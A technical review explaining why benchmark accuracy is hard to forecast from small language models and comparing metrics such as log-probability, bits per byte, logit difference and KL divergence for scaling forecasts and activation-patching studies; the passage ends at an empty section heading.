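### From log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point in the calculation where the predictability disappears. A program scores a multiple-choice question in four steps:

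1. It computes the log-probability of the right choice, in competition with everything else the model could write.
2. It converts this to a probability.
3. It divides by the total probability of the listed choices, which gives the right choice's share.
4. It counts the answer as correct if that share is the largest.

The researchers tested five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, across the models of one family. A correlation near 1 means that the score on that question rises steadily with compute. These are the results for ARC Challenge, using rank correlation:

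| Metric | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right choice | about 90% |
| Probability of the right choice | about 90% |
| Share among the listed choices | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% or slightly less |
| Accuracy | lower still |

The first two rows match because taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the models. Most of the loss comes at the third step, when the wrong choices enter the calculation. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. For each of three correlation measures, the metrics came out in this order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

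#### Probability on wrong choices

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the drop with an example. Suppose a model gives the right choice a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the other three choices have 0.2 each, the model picks the right one and its accuracy is 1, but if one of them has the remaining 0.6, the model picks that one and its accuracy is 0. So even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 isn't enough to predict the accuracy.

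With four choices, a model's answer is certain to be wrong if the correct choice's share of the probability is below 0.25, because some other choice must then have more than 0.25. The outcome is uncertain only when the share is between 0.25 and 0.5. The paper's claim that a share below 0.5 carries little information about accuracy is therefore a little too strong.

The wrong choices also hide the trend itself. Larger models tend to give higher probabilities to the wrong choices as well as the right one, perhaps because they know more about the subject and about how such answers are worded. Suppose the log-probabilities for one question change like this:

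| | Small model | Large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice | −12.0 | −8.0 | +4.0 |
| Strongest wrong choice | −12.5 | −9.0 | +3.5 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

If each log-probability also varies randomly by about 0.5 between models, the rise of 4.0 will still be obvious, but the rise of 0.5 in the difference could easily disappear or reverse. Accuracy depends only on whether that difference is above zero. In the real data, the probabilities of the wrong choices varied by many orders of magnitude among models that assigned the same probability to the right choice.

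The Brier score is continuous, but it is still hard to predict from smaller models. It is calculated from each answer's share of the total probability given to the listed choices, so it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which change unpredictably as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score in their 2023 paper on emergent abilities to smooth out jumps in accuracy.

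These shifts in probability among the wrong choices also don't cancel out when researchers average over many questions. The same shift can have no effect on one question and change the model's answer on another, depending on how close each wrong choice's probability is to the right one's. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong choice on every question, but they haven't shown that such trends can be extrapolated.

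These correlations are only indirect evidence about how well accuracy can be forecast. If every model in a family answers a question correctly, accuracy on that question has no correlation with compute, even though it is easy to predict. Developers also usually forecast the average over a benchmark, which can be much easier to predict than accuracy on a single question.

### Forecasting a score in two steps

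Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast benchmark averages by predicting a log-probability and then converting it to accuracy. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones.

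The first step predicts L, the loss on the right answers in bits per byte, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second step converts L to accuracy with an S-curve, which is flat near guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the top:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

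The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the small models, separately for each benchmark. They used about 1,400 checkpoints to fit the S-curve.

On four of eight benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D, without first predicting the loss, gave an average error of more than 30 points.

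The errors of the two steps can add up or cancel. For the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the true values, they were:

| Benchmark | Loss, from size and data | Accuracy, from the true loss | Accuracy, both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

On ARC Challenge, the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy, so the errors compounded. On WinoGrande, which is not one of the eight main benchmarks, the combined forecast was more accurate than the second step alone. The error in the predicted loss must have partly offset the error in the second step's curve, and there is no reason to expect the same with another model. Reports of two-step forecasts should therefore give the error of each step.

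#### Where two-step forecasts break

A small error in the loss matters most where the S-curve is steep. Suppose accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, with k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8. Forecasting the loss 0.05 too low makes the predicted accuracy about 7 points too high if the true loss is 0.80, but less than 1 point too high if it is 1.30, where the curve is nearly flat. But small models on that flat part provide little information about where the steep part begins. The same difficulty arises in predicting an ability that seems to appear suddenly.

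Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the prediction error from 1.3% to 18.3% on MMLU and from 1.4% to 7.2% on HellaSwag, even though accuracy depends on the wrong answers. It did better on a few smaller benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web text cut the error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but predicted MMLU accuracy less well than the loss on the right answers did.

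These results are compatible with Schaeffer's explanation. All the models in the experiment had the same design and training data mixture. If the probabilities of the wrong choices follow a similar pattern on average across such models, the S-curve can account for their effect without anyone measuring them. The curve may stop predicting accuracy well when the training data changes, because models with the same loss on the right answers could then differ more in the probabilities they give the wrong ones.

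In a broader test, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether task scores followed a simple curve as the models' loss on general text fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend. This is a good reason to plot the data before trusting a fitted curve, although the 39% isn't a success rate for Bhagia's method, which uses the loss on each benchmark's own answers.

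The text used to measure loss also affects which models look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, RedPajama and C4, on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. Using the same models and CoQA scores for both comparisons, they found that the RedPajama models scored better than C4 models with the same loss on web text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on program code.

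Some forecasts fail because the small models were badly tuned, which can happen with any metric. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each size. They found no usable curve with 4 or 16 combinations per size, but with 256 the curve accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Smaller models are more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

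Bhagia and colleagues tested whether a small model could show which benchmarks will be hard to forecast before anyone trains the large model. They measured how much the small model's loss varied over its last ten checkpoints and compared this with the error of the second step. Across ten benchmarks the correlation was 0.82, but it falls to about 0.33 without WinoGrande, which has by far the highest value on both measures. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecast error and the variation in the large model's own score near the end of training. Benchmarks whose results vary more between checkpoints do seem harder to forecast, but the small model's checkpoints are a weaker predictor of forecast error than the 0.82 suggests.

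### Choosing between training datasets

A developer who only wants to know which of two datasets is better may not need to forecast scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. They defined the better dataset of each pair as the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy, averaged over the seeds. The benchmarks were ten multiple-choice tests in the cloze format.

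Ranking the datasets by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. Eight methods of extrapolating a curve from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. The standard two-step method had an average error of about 3 percentage points, which is small for a score forecast but too large to separate two datasets whose scores differ by 1 point, unless the forecast is wrong by the same amount for both.

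Magnusson and colleagues then kept large-model accuracy as the target and changed the metric for the small models. They tried five, mostly after correcting for answer length:

- the probability of the right choice
- the total probability of all the listed choices
- the right choice's share of that total
- the margin, or the right choice's probability minus that of the strongest wrong choice
- accuracy.

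At most small model sizes, the first two metrics predicted which dataset was better at least as well as the other three did, and on five of the ten benchmarks they were clearly better. The share and the margin behaved much like accuracy, although both are continuous. This fits the finding that a metric is hard to predict more because it depends on the wrong answer choices than because it uses a threshold.

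The total probability works as a predictor even though it also rises when a model makes wrong answers more probable. Wiegreffe and colleagues had shown that it can rise a lot while accuracy stays at chance. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total indicates whether a model has seen text from the benchmark's subject area. That could help predict which dataset will work better later, even if the total doesn't measure what the small model knows.

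Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the large model's compute, accuracy and the metrics that behave like it tended to become better predictors than the two plain probabilities, which sometimes got worse as compute increased.

On benchmarks where small models solve almost none of the problems, scoring them by the probability of the right answer instead of by accuracy can make their results useful for prediction. On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, this change raised decision accuracy from little better than guessing to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near the level of guessing, and rose above 80% only when the researchers also scored the large models by the probability of the right answer.

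#### Signal, noise and the choice of target

Heineman and colleagues explain why some metrics rank datasets better than others. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the variation in one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. If models trained on two datasets score 1 point apart, but scores move by 2 points between checkpoints, the order is largely due to chance. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal and noise each had little correlation with it on their own.

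They then replaced each benchmark's usual metric with bits per byte on the right answer. Here are some of the results for models with 150 million parameters, used to rank datasets for models with 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MBPP | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
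| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BBH | 64.7% | 55.0% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks, but the two columns have different targets because the formula uses the same metric for the small and large models. The 95.3% for HellaSwag is how often bits per byte in small models correctly predicts which dataset gives better bits per byte in large models, not which gives higher HellaSwag accuracy.

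The choice of target makes a large difference in mathematics. Minerva MATH rises from chance to 90% in the table, but DataDecide found no such gain on its mathematics benchmarks when the target was large-model accuracy. One possible reason is that billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that ranking them by accuracy gives mostly noise. If so, bits per byte might be the better target, but someone would have to show that it predicts which dataset produces a model that solves more problems at a larger size. Neither experiment compared datasets using models larger than 1 billion parameters.

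Bits per byte also lowered the error of two-step score forecasts on 73% of benchmarks, again with each metric predicting itself. SQuAD, a reading test, was an exception, with the error rising from 7.6% to 27.8%. This increase looks worse than it is because the large model's true value on SQuAD was small. Another set of forecasts in the same paper implies that it was only about 0.15 bits per byte, so an error of 0.05 is a third of it. On CommonsenseQA, a slightly larger error of 0.06 is only 9% of the true value. Percentage errors in accuracy and in bits per byte therefore aren't comparable.

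### Scoring every token of a worked solution

On problems that take long reasoning, a small model may give the final answer a negligible probability. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) therefore score each model by running it once over an expert's step-by-step solution and checking how well it predicts each token. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. A model that couldn't solve the problem may still predict many of the steps.

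The ten metrics computed at each token include log-probability, rank, whether the expert's token is among the model's top one, two, three or five predictions, and entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Combining each metric with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as by rarity, gives 80 proxy metrics.

The first experiment ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. The researchers chose or fitted the proxies on four tests and checked them on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The table gives the average rank correlation with true accuracy:

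| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| Best single proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Combination of three | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

Unlike plain loss, the combinations require known accuracies for some models on some tests. The researchers fitted the combinations on 60% of the models and then ranked all 18, including those used for fitting, so the result is better evidence about new tests than about new models.

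The second experiment used the DataDecide models to rank datasets. Unlike the bits-per-byte comparison, it tested predictions of the large models' accuracy. The best proxy was the share of tokens for which the expert's token ranked in the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. It ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly with models that needed about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy required roughly 10,000 times as much compute for the same result.

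Whether a token is in the top five is a threshold metric, so a metric doesn't have to be continuous to forecast well. The average over many thousands of tokens changes gradually because small improvements move some tokens across the threshold at every stage. The 85% is probably somewhat optimistic because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 candidate metrics after seeing the results. Choosing the metric on some of the datasets and testing it on the rest would show how optimistic it is.

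The third experiment used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute alone. But the proxies had the smallest error on only five of ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy they were off by 4.9 points, while web-text loss was off by 0.1. On OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. The paper describes the proxies as comparable even on benchmarks where another predictor did better, which isn't true of these two. Each benchmark had only one final checkpoint to forecast, so some of the proxies' wins and losses must be due to chance.

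Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single proxy was best in all three experiments. Anyone using the method has to choose metrics again for each kind of forecast, based on models whose scores are already known.

### Which metric for which forecast

| Forecast | Metric for the small models | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answers | Log-probability or bits per byte | Poorly tuned small models |
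| Accuracy of a larger model of the same design, trained on the same data | Log-probability, converted to accuracy with an S-curve | Errors in the two steps add up |
| Better of two datasets, from much smaller models | Probability of the right choice | The metric rewards familiarity with the subject |
| Better of two datasets, from models near the target size | Accuracy | Noise between seeds and checkpoints |
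| Order of models from different families on difficult reasoning tests | Several token metrics on worked solutions, combined | The combination may not suit new models |

A metric that is easy to predict can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose two datasets produce large models with these log-probabilities on a typical question:

| | Right choice | Strongest wrong choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
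| Dataset A | −8.0 | −7.5 | wrong |
| Dataset B | −9.0 | −10.0 | right |

Dataset A might contain more text in the style of the benchmark, which makes all the choices more probable. If small models predict the first column perfectly, a developer who compares the datasets by log-probability or bits per byte will pick A and get the less accurate model, because these metrics don't compare the right choice with the wrong ones.

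The developer can check for this before relying on a metric by using datasets for which both small and large models already exist, such as the 25 in DataDecide. The developer measures how often the small models' log-probabilities pick the dataset whose large model has the higher accuracy, rather than the higher log-probability.

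## Finding the components behind a behaviour

Interpretability researchers also use per-token metrics within a single model, to find out which components produce a behaviour. Their usual method is activation patching. An activation is the list of numbers a component outputs while the model reads a prompt. Patching means replacing that list with the one the same component produced on a different prompt.

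The components are mostly attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a researcher can test all 144 heads one by one.

### Three runs and a score

The standard test case is the John-and-Mary task (indirect object identification). After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the right answer is "Mary" and the foil is "John". Patching takes three runs of the model:

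1. In the clean run, the model reads this prompt and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a similar prompt with a different answer, for example one that ends in "Mary gave a book to".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the output moves back towards "Mary", the component carries information about which name to give. Researchers often divide the movement by the whole distance between the corrupted and clean runs:

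score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The table shows an invented example in which the probabilities of the two names always sum to 0.5.

| Run | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" | "Mary" beats "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | 0.476 | yes |
| Corrupted | −3.0 | 0.024 | no |
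| Patched | −1.2 | 0.116 | no |
| Score of the patched head | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The same head recovers 30% of the behaviour, 20% or none of it, depending on the metric.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can pick out different components. If the model needs two heads together, restoring one of them in the corrupted run does nothing, but corrupting either one in the clean run disrupts the behaviour. If either head alone is enough, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one does nothing. A component can therefore score zero on any metric because of the direction of patching.

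### Which token position matters more

Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact in its middle MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested how much the evidence for this depends on the metric. They used 145 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the subjects are the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. On the clean prompts, the model assigned the right token an average probability of 49%, and the average logit difference was 6.85.

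They corrupted the subject in two ways. One was to swap it for the subject of the paired prompt. The other, which Meng and colleagues had used, was to add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens at the model's input. Zhang and Nanda then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens:

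| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last subject token matters more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less when measured by logit difference. With a swapped subject, the last token matters more on both metrics, but by a wide margin only on probability. Zhang and Nanda found that probability also tends to give the last subject token more weight in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

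This could be because probability is an S-shaped function of the logit. Suppose the right answer starts at probability 0.01 and a patch changes only its logit. One group of layers adds 4 to the logit at the last subject token, and three groups add 2 each at the middle tokens.

| | Last subject token | Middle subject tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of effects on logit difference | 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0.67 |
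| Sum of effects on probability | 0.35 | 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.18 | 1.9 |

When a token's probability is low, one large increase in its logit can raise that probability by more than several smaller increases measured separately, even if the smaller ones add up to a larger total. Measuring in probability therefore makes an effect look more concentrated in a few components than it is in the logits.

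The 0.77 is the least reliable of the four ratios. Swapping the subject makes a particular wrong answer more likely, such as "Kyoto", which is the natural foil. Noise favours no particular wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda took the foil from the paired prompt. The logit difference therefore compares "Paris" with a city that the noise doesn't make especially likely. The ratios also have no margins of error. It seems safe to say that the last subject token matters, but the claim that it matters several times as much as the middle ones depends on using probability as the metric.

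The type of corruption also made a large difference. When Zhang and Nanda patched only the last subject token, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject, whichever metric they used. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because the model never saw such inputs in training.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand which heads GPT-2 small uses for the John-and-Mary task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to, which harms the model's performance.

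Zhang and Nanda checked which of these heads patching could find. They swapped the second "John" for "Mary", patched each of the 144 heads over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. They detected the same five helpful heads using probability, logit difference and KL divergence. The results differed only for head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11, counting from 0), one of the two negative name movers, which was detected using logit difference and KL divergence but not probability.

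In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The detection cutoff was −0.027, so a harmful head had to lower the probability to 0.003 to count. Head 11.10 cut the probability by nearly three quarters, to about 0.008, but its effect of −0.022 didn't reach the cutoff.

The invented example above shows the same asymmetry. A patch that raises the logit difference by 1.8 raises the probability of "Mary" by 0.092, while a patch that lowers the logit difference by 1.8 lowers the probability by only 0.020, from 0.024 to 0.004. The logit difference and log-probability have no lower bound. If the probability fell from 0.03 to 0.008, for example, log-probability would fall by about 1.3.

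Head 11.10 was missed partly because of the cutoff. Its value of −0.022 is still 1.7 standard deviations below the average, so ranking the heads instead might well have revealed it. But in another test, Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which lowered the right name's probability to 0.0005. They then detected neither negative head using probability, but still found both using logit difference.

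Probability has more room to fall if the corruption is milder. With noise, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, and both negative heads appeared. Patching in the opposite direction should also help, because the right name has a probability of about 0.48 in the clean run and disabling a negative head can raise it a lot. Zhang and Nanda didn't test that direction.

The researchers ran the same comparison on two other tasks. In one, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. In the other, a four-layer model fills in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The table shows how many heads they detected with each metric when they corrupted prompts by swapping tokens. For the Python task, it counts pairs of a head and a token position.

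| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, second "John" swapped | 5 helpful, 2 harmful | 5 helpful, 1 harmful | 5 helpful, 2 harmful |
| Names, first "John" and "Mary" replaced | 3 helpful, 2 harmful | 1 helpful | 3 helpful |
| Later year | 5 helpful | 3 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 harmful |
| Python documentation | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Probability never gives a longer list than the other two metrics. In the Python task, the two heads that all three metrics detected generally had the largest effects, so the choice of metric seems to matter most for components of moderate importance. A longer list isn't necessarily better. On the later-year task, Zhang and Nanda note that earlier studies had also found the four helpful heads that KL divergence detected, but they don't say this of the fifth head on the logit-difference list, which may be a real discovery or a false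 alarm.

The logit difference on that task has its own flaw. Zhang and Nanda summed the logits of all later years and subtracted the logits of all earlier ones. If the starting year is 1745, 54 two-digit endings are later and 45 are earlier, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the metric by 9 without changing any probability. Averaging the logits in each group instead of summing them would avoid this.

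### Why logit difference suits patching

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. At the end, the model rescales the total and multiplies it by one list of numbers per token to get that token's logit. If the rescaling stays about the same, the logit difference is a plain sum:

logit difference = contribution of head 1 + contribution of head 2 + ... + contribution of the last MLP layer

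Each component's contribution is its output multiplied by the difference between two lists, the one for "Mary" minus the one for "John". A head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount therefore contributes zero, which Zhang and Nanda consider an advantage.

The sum is exact only for what a component writes directly to the output. Later components also read the residual stream and can react to a patch. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when a researcher disables the name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would seem to contribute only 0.6, and no metric computed from the output can correct for this.

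#### Damage that looks like recovery

Damage to the model can also raise the logit difference, as in the earlier example where all tokens became equally likely. This risk is high in patching because the corrupted run usually favours the foil.

Two recent studies guard against this. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches all 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reports each answer's log-probability alongside the logit difference. If a patch has merely done damage, the wrong answer's log-probability falls while the right answer's does not rise much. *Test, then Route* (2026) measures both how far a patch moves the logit difference and whether it flips the answer, and counts a flip only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. That check protects the count of flips, but the logit-difference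 score would need it too.

#### Trouble with the denominator

Dividing a patch's effect by the distance between the clean and corrupted runs can cause errors too. If the model gets the clean prompt wrong, with a logit difference of −1.0, and the corrupted prompt gives −0.5, the distance is −0.5. A patch that takes the logit difference from −0.5 to −1.0 then scores a perfect 1, even though it makes the model more wrong. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) fixes this by dividing by the absolute value of the distance, so the patch scores −1.

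A distance close to zero is just as troublesome, because it can turn a tiny effect into a huge score that dominates the average. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) therefore leaves out prompt pairs with small distances. On one task this removed 27 of 256 pairs. The results apply only to the remaining pairs, where the model clearly distinguishes the two cases.

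Probability-based scores can have this problem more severely. Zhang and Nanda reproduced an earlier study's metric for arithmetic in GPT-J. It divides the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. If a patch raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 99, even though the model still almost never gives the right answer. The metric peaked extremely sharply at certain layers, and Zhang and Nanda traced the sharpness to these tiny denominators.

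### The case for KL divergence

With KL divergence, a component's score is how much closer the patch brings the whole output distribution to that of the clean run:

score = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

KL divergence doesn't need a foil, so it is convenient for tasks with many acceptable answers and for experiments that use noise as the corruption. It also registers any departure from the clean run, whether that helps or harms the right answer. Conmy and colleagues proposed it partly for that reason, since leaving out harmful heads can make a partial circuit look better than the full model.

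However, KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift of probability from "the" to "a". It also doesn't reliably reveal harmful heads. On the later-year task, it detected one that logit difference missed. But when Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, KL divergence missed both negative name movers, which logit difference found.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends logit difference in general and considers KL divergence reasonable. Its warning that probability can miss harmful components comes from Zhang and Nanda, so it isn't independent support for that point.

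KL divergence can seem to show no effect when another metric shows a clear one. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), patching changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of only about 0.00000001. Yet the overlap between the five most probable tokens before and after patching fell from 0.97 at the first layers to about 0.67 at layer 32. The paper leaves out the KL results because they are so small.

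The KL values may be more informative than the top-five overlap. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence this small means that no token's probability changed by more than about 0.00007. The tokens that entered or left the top five must have been nearly tied or very improbable, so the overlap mostly measures changes that would hardly ever affect what the model writes. However, the program may have averaged the KL terms over the vocabulary instead of summing them, which would make the result tens of thousands of times too small. A value this small is a reason to check the code before choosing between the metrics.

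### Large shifts that flip few answers

A patch can change the logit difference a lot without changing many answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* contains an example from GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. The researchers patched between sentences that differ only in which name comes first, to make the model give the wrong name. They replaced a whole activation in some experiments and only its value along one direction in others.

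They report two metrics. One is the fractional fall in logit difference, which is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if it makes the two names equally likely. The other is the share of prompts on which the model then predicts the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | Average fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
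| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction that most affects the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The trained direction in the MLP layer flips almost none of the model's answers, but it reduces the logit difference, which measures the model's preference for the right name, by 46.7%. The average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so this fall would leave about 1.9 and reduce the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The researchers prefer to measure the fractional fall in logit difference because several components often contribute to the same behaviour. Three components with an effect of this size would together be enough to change the answer if their effects add up.

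The same table shows why a continuous metric isn't sufficient evidence. The paper's main conclusion is that the model doesn't normally use this MLP direction. Patching the whole layer doesn't push the answer towards the wrong name. The trained direction combines one part that differs between the prompts but can't affect the output with another that can affect the output but hardly differs between the prompts. Patching along this direction carries the difference from the first part into the second, which creates an effect that doesn't occur when the model runs normally. When the researchers removed the part that can't affect the output, the fall in logit difference shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%.

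So logit difference measured the effect of the patch correctly, but the patch was misleading. Someone who looked only at flipped answers would have been right to ignore this direction, but only by luck, because they would also have ignored a genuine component with an effect of the same size. Patching the whole component as a control distinguishes the two cases.

An average fall above 100% doesn't guarantee that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not, although the paper explains it that way. The direction that most affects the name movers has an average fall of 111.5% but flips only 45.1% of answers. To see how this can happen, suppose the falls on three prompts were 90%, 90% and 160%. They would average 113%, but only the third answer would change. Prompts on which the model initially had only a slight preference can also produce very large percentages, because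 the metric divides by that preference.

### Agreement between metrics, and larger models

Different metrics sometimes lead to the same components. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, looked for the parts of a model that make it follow instructions. They copied either activations or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from parts of an instruction-tuned model into its base model. For an instruction to answer in English capitals, they scored components of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. One score measured how closely an internal activation matched a direction associated with following the instruction. The other used KL divergence on the next-token distribution.

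The two maps of important components were nearly identical, and the lists of the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons (the individual units of an MLP layer) overlapped heavily. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which internal score Sun and colleagues chose, but it doesn't show that probability and logit difference would agree, because neither score depends on a particular answer token. The comparison also covers only one model and one instruction.

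*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) comes closer to comparing per-token metrics. It reports that results did not differ significantly whether they were based on the right answer's logit, the wrong answer's logit or the difference between the two. But that difference is calculated from the two logits, so agreement among the three metrics is weaker evidence than agreement with probability or accuracy would be.

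No one seems to have directly repeated Zhang and Nanda's comparison on models larger than GPT-J. Later studies of newer models mostly adopt their advice. For example, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies the John-and-Mary task and the logit difference to LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options. It checks whether a patch makes the right option rank first, and compares the change in that option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. These studies show that the metrics are usable on newer models. It is still an open question whether probability would miss harmful heads in those models, although probability cannot fall below zero in a model of any size.

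In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used two metrics on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They inserted ("patched") activations from the end of an instruction into a run without the instruction and measured how much the right answer recovered. Patching two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each alone, so they concluded that the layers interact.

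Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly measured the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second and so on. This metric can make two patches appear to have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, even if their effects on the logits simply add up. For example, if each patch alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, the reciprocal rank rises by 0.09. If both together move it to rank 1, it rises by 0.99. The researchers found the same pattern in the answer's raw logit, which is better evidence that the patches interact. But they note that a patch can raise the logits of all tokens at once, which is why they relied mainly on rank.

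The logit difference would avoid both problems. Some of their tasks pair two instructions for the same word, such as naming an animal's colour and stating whether it can fly, so each instruction's answer could be the foil for the other.

### An order of work

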